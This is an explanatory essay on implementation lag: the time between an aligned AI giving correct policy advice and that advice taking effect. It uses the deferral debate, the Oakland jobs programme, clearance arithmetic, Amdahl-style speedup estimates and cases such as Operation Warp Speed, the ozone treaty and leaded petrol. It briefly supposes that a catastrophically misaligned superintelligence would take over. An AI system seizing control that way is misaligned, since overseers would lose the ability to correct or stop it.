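# From good AI advice to results: how long it takes to carry out a policy when AI speeds up change

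## Why correct advice might not be enough

Implementation lag is the time between knowing what to do and seeing the effect of doing it. In government, a legislature has to pass a law, a treasury has to pay for it, an agency has to hire and train staff, builders may have to build something, and the public has to cooperate. Advanced AI makes this lag more important because it could produce sound policy advice in minutes, while technology and the problems that come with it move faster than any government has had to cope with.

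New Jersey's unemployment insurance programme is a small example. It has 7,119 pages of active regulations, too many for an agency that may suddenly face ten or twenty times its usual number of claims. Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the Recoding America Fund, which campaigns to modernise American government, discussed these pages in *State Capacity for the AI Era*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview. An AI system could draft a much shorter set of rules, but legislators and officials would still have to repeal the old statutes, regulations and guidance and adopt new ones. Until they did, nothing would change for laid-off workers.

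The harder cases involve AI much more capable than it needs to be to draft regulations. An aligned AI reliably tries to do what the people it serves want, and advises them honestly. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks. Suppose that an aligned AI gives correct advice and that leaders accept it. Both assumptions are optimistic, but they let us focus on whether the advice can take effect before it is too late to help.

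Whether correct advice is enough depends partly on how fast the world is changing. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up research, including AI research, so much that decades of progress take a few years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that such a period is likely and could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They estimate that once AI contributes as much research effort as humans do, its contribution would keep growing at least 25-fold a year on current trends, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

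Faster technology does not make people think or learn faster, and many political institutions keep fixed calendars. The same history would happen sooner only if everything accelerated equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second way to picture the change, in which the technology of 1925 to 2025 arrives on its actual schedule but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology moves ten times as fast, a measure that needs four years to carry out takes effect after forty years' worth of technological change at the old pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests more tentatively that regulators, democratic procedures, legal frameworks and infrastructure might fall behind, and that the costs of transition plausibly rise with its speed.

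### The case for deferral

Many people who expect superintelligence see little reason to prepare for any of this now. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with this view, but present the argument for it as a dilemma. If superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and all other preparation will be irrelevant. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems. Either way, the only preparation worth making today is alignment work. Leaving a problem until aligned superintelligence can help with it is called deferral, or "punting" in much of the literature.

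MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the argument for many problems, such as drug discovery. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, a chemist who looks for candidates by hand today makes a difference only to the years before that AI arrives, because its output will then far exceed the earlier work. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technologies that shape human preferences, since both will probably come late in an intelligence explosion, though they would like at least a few people to build up expertise.

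Drug development also shows a limit to the argument for leaving work to future AI. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI might invent thousands of remarkable drugs, but that people would still have to run human trials and take each drug through the regulatory process. The search for candidates can therefore wait, but someone who wants the drugs to reach patients quickly has a reason to work on trial capacity and approval rules beforehand, because these will delay drugs discovered by AI just as they delay those discovered by chemists.

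The point generalises. Let S be the date on which aligned superintelligence arrives, L the implementation lag of the measure it recommends, and D the date by which the measure has to be working. Ignoring the time the AI needs to think, deferral succeeds only if

S + L ≤ D.

Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030, a treaty has to be in force by 2033, and states need five years to negotiate and ratify it. If they start in 2030, the treaty will take effect in 2035, two years late, however good its text. To meet the deadline, negotiators would have to start in 2028, with whatever advice they could get then. The dilemma leaves out the time needed to carry out a policy (L), which is harmless when L is short or the deadline (D) is distant.

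### What MacAskill and Moorhouse say about time lags

Some of their objections to deferral would hold even if advice took effect instantly. A challenge may come before any AI can deal with it. For example, a small group could use AI of middling ability to seize a country or a company, and would then control the later superintelligence. An opportunity may also close. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. They could agree to share while neither knows who will lead, but once one of them has superintelligence, it has little reason to agree.

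Time lags are a separate objection, which applies even if a challenge arises late and everyone's interests in it stay the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several examples.

Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and the two writers expect that superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up dramatically. They do not rule out a large speedup, and the same paper describes AI diplomats that could broker agreements between rivals, and AI delegates that could examine both sides' secrets, report only the agreed terms and forget the rest. Those tools would shorten the search for acceptable terms, but they would help less once a government has the terms and must still win over a parliament or a reluctant ally.

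Their next example is human training. If people stay in charge after superintelligence arrives, they will still make enormously important decisions, based partly on what they already know and believe. That knowledge might not adapt fast enough once the intelligence explosion is under way, so much could depend on whether they learned the background earlier. AI tutoring should help. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill imagined politicians waking to a perfectly pitched briefing on what had happened overnight, but added that they would need to be familiar with such a product in advance.

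They consider the lag in replacing people in power particularly important. Political terms normally last years, chief executives' tenures vary more but are similar in length, and finding a replacement can take months or years. The people in office when superintelligence arrives may therefore have won their positions well before anyone could ask it who should hold them. They will decide what to use it for, which could be broad benefit, private advantage or a harmful ideology. Early action can influence who those people are, but this may no longer be possible later.

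Speeding up government procedures can itself require a slow procedure. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours that countries might hold elections more often when technology is moving ten or a hundred times faster. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that in the United States this would take a constitutional amendment. Wiblin and MacAskill also discussed running Congress around the clock, with members working in shifts, but both thought that even getting agreement to do this would probably take too long.

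MacAskill and Moorhouse show that the delays exist and explain why intelligence alone may not remove them, but they don't establish how long the delays would be, and "years" could mean anything from a nuisance to a disaster. Delays can also arise after a leader accepts the advice. MacAskill expects government to adopt AI more slowly than private firms because of procurement rules and data privacy concerns, so a president might accept an AI's plan while the department responsible for it is still waiting for permission to use the software.

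A more drastic response is to delay superintelligence. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* agrees that these problems cannot wait until after superintelligence, but objects to tackling them one at a time, since a single unsolved problem could still be catastrophic. It proposes a global moratorium on superintelligence, which would give people more time to work on all of the problems. But states would have to negotiate and enforce the moratorium, so it would itself take time to implement.

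### Three views of how far AI can shorten the delay

Pahlka thinks execution limits what advice can achieve. She says AI can rewrite a law or policy but cannot get it adopted, and that the political system is the binding constraint. She once believed that showing how foolish a rule was would be enough to remove it. After fifteen years of reform work, she thinks nearly every bad rule has supporters, often people whose business depends on the dysfunction. Legislators may also agree on a programme's rules but not on its purpose. One may want to keep people out of emergency rooms and another to keep costs down, so an adviser that asks them what the programme is for will get different answers.

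In *You're mad at policy, not AI*, published in The Nevada Independent, IT manager David Colborne discusses his state's AI tool for unemployment appeals. He expects it to produce the same poor results sooner if the underlying rules don't change.

Pahlka says that nobody has really tested whether political leaders are willing to simplify programmes, because nobody has been able to show them what a simpler programme would look like. AI makes it much easier to show them a concrete alternative, which they might then accept.

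Shulman takes a broader view of advice, in which a good adviser asked how to reach a goal would also identify the obstacles, such as a regulation to cancel, an official to replace, or a committee about to lose three days by going home for the weekend. His extended example is the COVID-19 pandemic. He thinks AI would also end the shortage of capable, trusted people who can make sure decisions are carried out at every level. He expects political incentives to change too, because leaders would risk less blame for a bold decision if they could cite advice the public knows to be honest, and more blame if they ignored it.

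Wiblin objected to Shulman that politics is about power as well as understanding, and that a party hoping to see the government fail could ask its own AI advisers how to slow things down. Shulman replied that such sabotage depends on voters blaming the wrong people. He argued that if even 5% of voters took honest AI assessments seriously and switched sides accordingly, the effect on politicians' incentives could be enormous. But he does not think good advice can overcome every obstacle, and he spoke of "great inertia and resistance" when discussing changes to constitutions and electoral rules to prevent a seizure of power.

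Pahlka and Shulman disagree more about what the obstacles are than about whether they exist. The AI advisers Shulman describes can help when an official stalls out of ignorance, overwork or fear of blame. But if a contractor or faction gains from the delay, correctly identifying the problem doesn't remove the opposition, and someone still has to outvote it or buy it off.

People who expect rapid automation of industry give another answer, which is that AI will both recommend the work and do it, so the delay will shrink. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses US industrial data to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, although the first doubling would take several years. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, MacAskill and his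 colleague Tom Davidson discuss the case for doubling times of a week. MacAskill is not contradicting himself, because factories could multiply at that pace while parliaments still took as long to act as they do now.

Binder expects regulation and slow adoption to delay this growth without stopping it, because any state or country that allows the robots will grow rich and its neighbours will feel pressure to follow. That reasoning works for measures that reward early adopters, but it fits poorly with a treaty, which restrains its members and may reward countries that stay out. Binder also calls a few years of diffusion a rounding error compared with the uncertainty over when human-level AI will arrive. That is fair if the question is whether industry will eventually be transformed, but for a safeguard that has to be working before the transformation, those few years may be all the time available.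 He also expects the biggest constraints on using the new abundance well to be political rather than physical.

### Evidence that could tell them apart

The three views imply different main causes of delay. Past programmes can show how much of the delay came from not knowing what to do or lacking people to do it, how much from waiting for somebody's agreement, and how much from physical construction. The most informative cases are those where leaders wanted the result, the money was there and experts already knew the answer. If such programmes still took years, mostly because of disputes and approvals, that would support Pahlka's view. If they moved quickly once someone competent had found and removed the obstacles, that would support Shulman's.

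History alone cannot settle whether correct advice is enough, because no past government had an unlimited supply of expert staff, and Shulman can fairly say that AI would change that. Programmes in which AI has already shortened one step are therefore important evidence, even though there are few of them. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* summarises ProPublica's reporting that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer was content with rules that were "good enough". The useful measurement there is the time from the decision to regulate until a rule is in force and has survived any court challenge, because that total might barely change even if drafting took only an afternoon.

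Testing Binder's view requires a different comparison, between the time a project spends under construction and the time it spends waiting for permits, money and grid connections. If automation shortens construction and the project opens earlier by about as much, physical work was the constraint, but if crews finish sooner and the building then stands idle waiting for a licence, the constraint was something else.

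## Listing the steps and estimating the delay

To judge whether advice can take effect in time, a planner needs at least a rough estimate of the implementation lag. The planner can get one by working backwards from the result. Suppose a government wants inspectors to be visiting chemical plants by a certain date. Before then an agency must train them, before that it must hire them, and before that a legislature must approve their salaries and pass a law allowing them to enter the plants. Richard Elmore, a scholar of public policy, named this method backward mapping in 1979. For each step the planner writes down how long it should take, which other steps have to wait for it, and what it still lacks. Researchers have measured how long some steps take, such as writing federal regulations, but for many others the planner has to guess.

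Adding up all the durations would overstate the delay, because some steps can happen at the same time. Suppose the law takes ten months, hiring four, training six and fitting out an office five. The agency can fit out the office while it hires and trains, so the first inspection comes after twenty months instead of twenty-five. The law, the hiring and the training make up the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Saving a month on the law would bring the first inspection forward by a month, but finishing the office in a week would not bring it forward at all.

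### Where to start and stop the clock

Scholars of government often start counting later than this. Van Meter and Van Horn (1975), in *The Policy Implementation Process*, treat implementation as starting only once a legislature has passed a law and committed the money. That definition suits studies of how agencies work, but a planner with a deadline also has to count the months before the vote.

Van Meter and Van Horn also separate a programme's performance, meaning the services officials deliver, from its impact on the problem. Inspectors might visit every plant on schedule while accidents continue. This is less likely if the advice was correct, but even a good programme can take time to have an impact.

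Economists have a standard way of dividing up the whole period. In 1948 Milton Friedman, who doubted that governments could steady the economy by adjusting taxes and spending, distinguished the time needed to recognise a problem, to act on it, and for the action to have an effect. Later economists split the time needed to act into a decision lag and an action lag. In a recession, the recognition lag lasts from the fall in output until officials see it in their statistics. The decision lag lasts until they agree on a tax cut, the action lag until the tax cut reaches people's pay, and the effect lag until people spend the money and firms respond. Friedman worried that a stimulus that was right when officials proposed it might arrive after the recovery had begun and make the next boom worse.

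The implementation lag covers the decision, action and effect lags. It starts when someone knows what should be done, so it leaves out the recognition lag. An AI that spots a recession two months earlier lets the implementation lag start two months earlier, but doesn't shorten it.

The effect lag is easy to forget because it comes after the visible work is over. In *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, Miernyk (1977) discusses the highways that the US government was building through Appalachia to revive the region's economy. The highways were about half built, and he argued that nobody could expect major benefits until the system was finished, although a few completed stretches that linked interstate highways had already attracted new businesses. President Kennedy had signed the Area Redevelopment Act, which set up an earlier programme for depressed areas, in May 1961,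 but by 1964 most members of Congress would no longer support it. Miernyk thinks the programme probably never had enough time to work. Anyone estimating the effect lag should therefore note who could cancel the programme before it shows results.

### What each step lacks

Whether AI could shorten a step depends on what the step lacks, which the planner can't tell from its duration alone. Sometimes it lacks know-how, because nobody has worked out which valves fail or how to word the law so that it survives a court challenge. Sometimes everyone knows what to do, but the step lacks agreement or authority. The minister who wants the inspections may have no power to order them, and the finance ministry may refuse to pay. The step may also lack materials and time, such as spare parts, trained people, or the weeks that have to pass.

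AI advice supplies know-how directly, but it can help only indirectly with the other things a policy needs, such as legal authority, agreement and materials. An adviser might find an old statute that already lets the minister act, a compromise that the finance ministry would accept, or a design that needs fewer scarce parts. Advice like this could save years, but the finance ministry still has to agree to the compromise and a factory has to make the parts.

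Fixed time is the part of a step that more thinking does not shorten, such as a legal waiting period or the curing of concrete. A legislature can abolish a waiting period, though not the curing time, if enough of its members agree to. Part of what looks like a shortage of time may therefore be a shortage of agreement.

One way to sort the steps is to ask which would finish sooner if everyone involved knew everything the best adviser knows. Those steps are delayed by a lack of know-how, including the ones where people withhold their agreement out of ignorance. Pahlka and Shulman disagree largely about how many refusals would remain if everyone had that knowledge. Hill and Hupe (2025), in *Implementing Public Policy*, describe a similar distinction by Van Meter and Van Horn, who asked whether the people carrying out a policy understand it, whether they accept or reject it, and how strongly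 they feel about it. Advice helps most when the problem is that people misunderstand the policy.

Levin's *Day After an AIDS Vaccine is Discovered* applies this kind of thinking to a case where the scientists have already succeeded. Levin predicted long conflicts, during which more people would contract AIDS. Drug and insurance companies would fear criticism both for delaying the vaccine and for any later side effects. To protect themselves, they might stress its risks in public, which would undermine confidence in it before it reached the market. The forecast is plausible, and only part of the delay it describes comes from missing knowledge. Better data on side effects would settle some arguments, but companies would still worry about who would be blamed.

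### The Oakland programme

The best-known study of such delays concerns a jobs programme in Oakland, California. Congress created the Economic Development Administration (EDA) in 1965, and by 1966 the agency had $23 million for public works in the city and was promising about 3,000 jobs for the long-term unemployed. In one of the main projects, the Port of Oakland would use federal money to build an aircraft maintenance hangar and lease it to World Airways, a private company that would hire and help train unemployed residents.

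*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973) describes what happened next. The conditions for good advice were close to ideal. According to *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011), the government had appropriated the money, local people seemed to be in favour and there appeared to be very little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened on the ground.

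Negotiation took up the time. World Airways objected to any clause that would let the EDA take money back if the company hired too few people. In 1968 the port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than planned and asked the EDA to pay the difference. The agency used the request to press World Airways on hiring, then refused to pay in early 1969. Meanwhile, the training plan needed approval from the company, the EDA, California's employment department and units of two federal departments. They reviewed and renegotiated it for nearly two years before one of the federal departments vetoed it. The contracts for the hangar's architectural plans did not go out until mid-1971, nearly six years after Congress had acted.

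Pressman and Wildavsky described the causes of the delay as "prosaic and everyday". The project mostly lacked agreement. Participants had to obtain a great many approvals and then maintain each agreement after reaching it. Engineers already knew how to build hangars, and slow construction could hardly have caused the delay because construction had not begun.

The training was less straightforward. Many of Oakland's young unemployed had left school without basic skills, and Miernyk notes that an earlier federal programme to prepare them for ordinary jobs had not been notably successful. Possibly nobody knew how to do this part well, and better advice might have helped. Training was also separate from building the hangar, and the jobs depended on both. Completing the hangar in 1968 would have done little for the people the programme was meant to help unless they had also been trained to work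 in it.

Sources disagree about how badly the programme failed. Estimates that rely on the book suggest that the EDA had spent about $10 million by the end of 1971 and created at most 100 jobs. Miernyk, using the agency's own records, reports that it had spent more than $26 million on fifty-three projects by the end of 1972. He also quotes a letter to the *New York Times* in which Oakland's mayor, John Reading, claimed more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them held by members of minorities. The mayor was counting jobs at a marine terminal and an industrial park, which were separate from the hangar. Miernyk found that the available employment data covered too large an area to show who was right. If the mayor was right, part of the Oakland programme was late rather than a failure, though that might make no difference for advice with a deadline.

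### The arithmetic of clearances

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 points in the programme's history at which somebody had to make a decision before it could continue. Many of these decisions needed approval from several participants, so the programme needed 70 clearances in all. A clearance is one participant's approval of one decision.

If a programme needs n clearances, each has a probability p of coming through, and none of them affects the others, the chance of getting them all is

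pⁿ.

If each clearance has an 80% chance of being granted, the chance of success falls below one half after four clearances and to about 1 in 6 million after 70. At 95% each, the chance of getting all 70 is 2.8%, and even at 99% it is only 49%. Reluctance too slight to be called opposition can therefore stop a programme. As Hill and Hupe put it, cooperation at each link has to be very close to complete, or small shortfalls will add up to a large one.

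Governments don't really work this way, since a great many programmes with dozens of clearances do go ahead. Elinor Bowen offered an explanation in 1982. She still used probability theory, but dropped the assumptions that each participant is asked only once and that one answer has no influence on the next.

Managers who are refused a clearance can ask again. If each request has an 80% chance of success and they can ask up to three times, their chance of getting the clearance rises to 99.2%, since they fail only if they are refused three times in a row (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). The chance of getting all 70 clearances is then 57%, compared with 1 in 6 million if they can ask only once for each. If they can keep asking for ever, they will succeed eventually, but they will have to ask about 87 times on average instead of 70. If the participants act one at a time and each request takes two weeks,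 the extra requests add about eight months to the 140 weeks the process would already have taken. Asking again therefore turns much of the risk of failure into delay, which is worthwhile for a jobs programme but may be useless for a safeguard that has to be in place by a certain date.

Managers can also combine several clearances into one deal. If they grouped the 70 into ten packages, and each package had an 80% chance of approval, they would get all ten at the first attempt about 11% of the time. But a package may have a lower chance than a single clearance, because it gives everyone involved something to object to.

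Or they can first approach the participants whose approval will sway the rest. If the first ten each have an 80% chance of agreeing, and their agreement raises everyone else's chance to 99%, the chance of getting all 70 agreements at the first attempt is about 6%. One participant's actions can also make another less willing to agree. In Oakland, each attempt by the EDA to protect its hiring goals gave World Airways another reason to hesitate, and at one point the company apparently threatened to withdraw.

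The last of Bowen's tactics is to ask for less. If each clearance has a 95% chance of being granted, cutting a programme from 70 clearances to 40 raises its chance of getting them all from 2.8% to about 13%. This works well if the programme can succeed without the part that is cut. Dropping the training plan in Oakland would have removed many approvals, but few of the unemployed would have qualified for the jobs without it.

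Hill and Hupe also draw on Bowen's point that these participants rarely meet only once. A department that blocks its neighbour's project this month may need a favour from it next month. Game theory, the study of how people choose when the outcome depends on one another's choices, may therefore describe their behaviour better than a series of coin tosses. Repeated dealings make cooperation much more likely, but a newly created agency, or two governments that have never worked together, cannot count on this.

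These percentages are invented, as were Pressman and Wildavsky's. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for theirs and concluded that their model fits only one special case of how governments carry out policy. The calculation is more useful for comparing two versions of a plan than for predicting whether either will succeed. A planner with a deadline will usually find it more helpful to ask how long each participant takes to answer and how soon anyone can ask again after a refusal. A city planning office might look at a revised application within three weeks, while a parliament that has rejected a treaty might not reconsider it until after the next election.

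### How much faster AI could make a programme

Once the planner has a list of steps with durations, there is a simple formula for what AI can do about them. It comes from computing, where Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a task that the processors can share. If AI speeds up a fraction f of a programme's original duration by a factor of k, and the steps follow one another, the whole programme becomes faster by a factor of

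1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

A hypothetical programme takes 48 months: 12 for analysis and drafting, 12 for votes and waiting periods, 18 for building, and 6 for uptake by the public. If AI does the analysis and drafting 100 times faster, the share of time affected (f) is 0.25 and the speedup (k) is 100. The whole programme then takes about 36 months, which is only 1.33 times faster. If AI did the analysis and drafting a million times faster instead, the programme would finish less than four days sooner.

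To do better, AI has to shorten other steps as well. Suppose robots halve the building time, and better explanations and simpler forms halve the uptake time.

| | Original plan | Analysis and drafting 100 times faster | Building and uptake also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and drafting | 12 months | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Votes and waiting periods | 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| Building | 18 months | 18 | 9 |
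| Uptake | 6 months | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 48 months | 36 | 24 |
| Change during the programme, if the world changes ten times as fast | 40 years' worth | 30 years' worth | 20 years' worth |

If a four-year government programme is cut to two years but its votes and waiting periods still take one year, their share of the total rises from a quarter to half. Even if every other step were instantaneous, the programme would still take a year.

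In the last row, the 24-month programme takes half as long as the original but faces five times as much change as the original did at the old pace. To face no more change than the original did, it would have to finish in less than five months, which the votes alone make impossible.

Advice that was correct at the start may therefore need revision before it takes effect. Some advice will last longer. A rule that makes whoever causes an accident pay for the damage might survive twenty years of new technology, while a list of dangerous chemicals might be obsolete before inspectors start using it. The AI could update the list overnight, but if the list is part of the law, the legislature has to vote on the new version. In the worst case that takes another 12 months, during which another ten years' worth of change occurs. Faster analysis doesn't shorten this delay and might even lengthen it, since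 an adviser that produces a better plan every week gives everyone a reason to put off agreeing to the current one.

### Parallel steps and missing steps

The 48-month example is simpler than any real programme because each step begins when the one before it ends. In the formula, f is a share of the critical path, but it is easy to measure it in hours of work by mistake. Analysts and lawyers might account for 80% of a programme's staff time but only a quarter of its calendar time.

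The critical path can also change. Suppose the agency in the example has to hire and train staff while the builders are at work, and this takes ten months. As long as building takes 18 months, the training has no effect on the finishing date, and a planner could reasonably leave it off the list. When robots cut building to nine months, the training becomes the slower of the two, and the programme takes 25 months instead of the 24 the planner would estimate without it. Speeding up building further would not shorten the programme. Planners cannot simply scale down an estimate made for today's technology, because a large speed-up can expose delays they had no reason to measure before.

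Running approvals in parallel saves time, but less than one might expect, because the plan still has to wait for the slowest office. For example, a plan might need approval from ten offices, each of which normally takes four weeks but one time in ten runs into a problem and takes twenty. If all ten start on the same day, there is a 65% chance that at least one will take twenty weeks. Even so, the average wait is about 14 weeks, compared with 56 if the offices take turns. AI could help by preparing all ten applications at once, which few agencies have the staff to do.

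Doing steps at the same time, instead of one after another, can save more time. If builders did four months of work on the site while the legislature was still debating, the 24-month programme would take 20. Somebody would have to pay for that work before knowing whether the legislature would approve the programme.

The largest savings come from steps that turn out to be unnecessary. If an adviser found that the minister already had the power to start the programme, and that no waiting period applied, the 12 months of votes and waiting would disappear. This would save as much time as the hundredfold speed-up of all the analysis and drafting. The formula leaves out this saving because it treats the list of steps as fixed. But opponents may argue in court that the old law never covered a programme like this one, and then the planner has to replace the vote on the list with a lawsuit.

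Most lists of steps probably leave some out. Van Meter and Van Horn point out that legislatures and courts often record their votes, while decisions inside an agency are hard to isolate, and it can be difficult to say who the relevant people are. A planner who works from the published procedure will miss the deputy who holds the file for a month. According to *Can Implementation Work?*, legislators often pass a law as a compromise, leave its purpose vague and hand the confusion to an agency. Somebody then has to decide what the law means before anyone can carry it out, and this step takes time but appears in no plan. The same work quotes Pressman and Wildavsky's conclusion that people should normally expect new programmes to fail to get off the ground or, at best, to take a considerable time to do so.

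## Comparing the estimate with past programmes

An estimate built from a list of steps leaves out whatever the planner didn't foresee. The planner can check it against how long similar programmes took, since those times include unforeseen work and delays.

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team that was writing a textbook for a course on judgement and decision-making in Israeli secondary schools. He asked the members how much longer they would need, and they estimated between about 18 and 30 months. He then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years, but he had not used this knowledge in his own estimate. The team took about eight years. By then the education ministry had lost interest, and schools never used the book. Kahneman and his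 colleague Amos Tversky later called this kind of optimism the planning fallacy.

A planner can use such records to correct an estimate. Suppose the steps add up to 24 months, and five similar programmes took 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5 and 4 times as long as their planners had predicted. Multiplying 24 by the middle figure, 1.8, gives about 43 months. A planner who wants roughly a four in five chance of meeting the deadline would allow 60 months, because four of the five programmes took no more than 2.5 times as long as predicted.

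Past programmes can also make a planner too pessimistic. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer to develop. In January 2020, a planner using that record would have expected a COVID-19 vaccine in about 2030, but Americans were getting one by December 2020. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that many people had relied too heavily on how slow earlier vaccine trials were. He said they hadn't allowed for governments' greater willingness to hurry, or for the new mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus.

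When the estimate from the list of steps differs from the historical record, the planner should be able to name the steps that will go faster this time and explain why. So should anyone who expects AI to make a programme five times faster than its predecessors. Four well-known programmes show how much the slowest step can vary.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus in the second week of January 2020. Within days, Moderna and US government scientists had settled on the design of the vaccine that the company would later sell. In a sense they had the answer, but nobody could be sure until the trials ended, because a promising design can fail in people or harm them. Of the six vaccines that the US government backed, only two had authorisation by the end of January 2021.

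The government made its main decision on 15 May 2020, when it announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that the two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Companies began large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running, in some cases with the government bearing the financial risk. They combined or overlapped phases of the trials, and some ran animal studies at the same time as human trials. But they kept the usual safeguards, and every company tested its vaccine on a small number of people before testing it on thousands.

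The first Americans outside the trials got their shots on 14 December 2020, eleven months after the design and seven months after the decision. The trials were the longest step, at nearly nine months. Part of that time was fixed, because volunteers needed two doses and researchers then monitored them for about two months.

Operation Warp Speed aimed to produce 300 million doses. By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million, enough to give about one American in ten the two doses needed. GAO found that companies were short of suitable factories, materials and trained staff. One plant was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that were usually ready to ship within a week. Officials asked for 16 defence staff to fill in as quality inspectors at two plants and helped foreign engineers get visas to install equipment.

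By late April 2021 every American adult was eligible for a Covid-19 vaccine, and the country soon had more doses than people willing to take them. When the government ended its regular count in May 2023, nearly a fifth of Americans had not had a dose, including some infants but also a great many people who had refused.

Operation Warp Speed is good evidence for Shulman's view that programmes move quickly once leaders want the result and someone removes the obstacles. Officials and companies cut a ten-year process to eleven months without any AI advisers, by doing steps at the same time and accepting that some of the money might be wasted. The remaining delays came mostly from testing, production and the public's reluctance.

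### The ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Because the gases take time to rise and can last 40 to 150 years, the chemists thought the damage would probably keep growing after anyone first observed it, and that the atmosphere might take just as long to recover.

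According to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, the prediction led many people and some governments to give up CFCs in spray cans by 1980. *20 Questions and Answers*, the United Nations Environment Programme's official account, dates the first step towards a worldwide decision to 1985, when governments adopted a framework for cooperation. In the same year, scientists discovered that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which controls the production of CFCs and similar substances, on 16 September 1987, thirteen years after the warning.

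Allowable production of CFCs ended in January 2010, apart from a few very small exemptions. Emissions of ozone-destroying substances had peaked in the late 1980s, but chlorine and bromine levels in the stratosphere did not peak until the late 1990s and had fallen by only 18% by the end of 2022.

*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization, reports that scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from a 2022 assessment, and its full successor is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). If the Antarctic date is right, ozone there will have recovered 79 years after the treaty and 92 years after the warning.

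Most of that time is the effect lag. NOAA explains that levels of short-lived substances drop quickly when emissions fall, but levels of the main CFCs drop slowly. Better advice can't make these gases disappear sooner unless someone invents a way to remove them from the air.

Earlier agreement could have helped, and by more than the time saved in negotiations. If emissions have stopped and a gas has a lifetime of τ years, the time it needs to fall from a peak concentration P to an acceptable level R is

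τ × ln(P/R).

Suppose the lifetime is 100 years and negotiators take two years longer than necessary, during which further emissions raise the peak by 10%. The higher peak adds 100 × ln(1.1), or about 9.5 years, so the two-year delay postpones recovery by more than eleven years. The same could happen with any harm that accumulates while governments negotiate.

A long effect lag also makes success hard to see. NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Unusual weather caused this, and the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the atmosphere still held as much of the ozone-depleting substances as in 2000. Nearly four decades after signing the treaty, a government that judged it by that year alone might have thought it was failing.

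### Leaded petrol

Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped petrol engines from knocking, and drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. At a government conference in May 1925, public health experts warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the wider population. An expert committee reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban but wanted further research.

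The US government adopted limits on lead in petrol in 1973, 48 years after the conference. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, another 48 years later. The effect lag was short by comparison. As American refiners used less lead, the average amount in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. That could not undo the harm to people who had grown up breathing it.

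Know-how was partly missing at the start. In 1925 lead was known to be poisonous, but nobody had shown that the small amounts in exhaust harmed people, and for decades the industry paid for most of the research. An honest AI adviser could not have supplied that proof, but it could have pointed out that other additives, such as alcohol, also prevented knocking, and recommended that the government pay for independent studies before leaded petrol came into wide use.

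Later, the main problem was getting agreement. This became easier in the 1970s, when American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters. Lead ruins these, so the carmakers had their own reason to want unleaded petrol. By the mid-1980s few scientists still doubted that leaded petrol was harmful, so a lack of knowledge can explain little of the delay in countries that were still selling it twenty years later. Some refineries in those countries needed new equipment to make good petrol without lead, and somebody had to decide to pay for it. A well-advised government could have protected its own people within a few years, but the worldwide phase-out could not be complete until the last country stopped selling leaded petrol.

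### Smallpox and learning from the work itself

Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that vaccination could prevent smallpox, but the vaccine spoiled quickly in hot countries until researchers found a good way to mass-produce a freeze-dried version in the 1950s. The World Health Organization adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959. It had little money for this until 1966, when its member states approved a larger budget for a ten-year campaign beginning in January 1967. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia, fell ill in October 1977, about ten months after the target date.

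The estimate was nearly right even though the method changed a great deal. At first the campaign relied mainly on mass vaccination and aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in each affected country. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had to deal with an outbreak before most of his vaccine had arrived. He used missionaries' radios to find out which villages had cases, and his team vaccinated people in those villages and in places where the disease was likely to spread next. The outbreak ended even though much of the region's population was still unvaccinated. Finding cases and vaccinating the people around them became the campaign's most important method.

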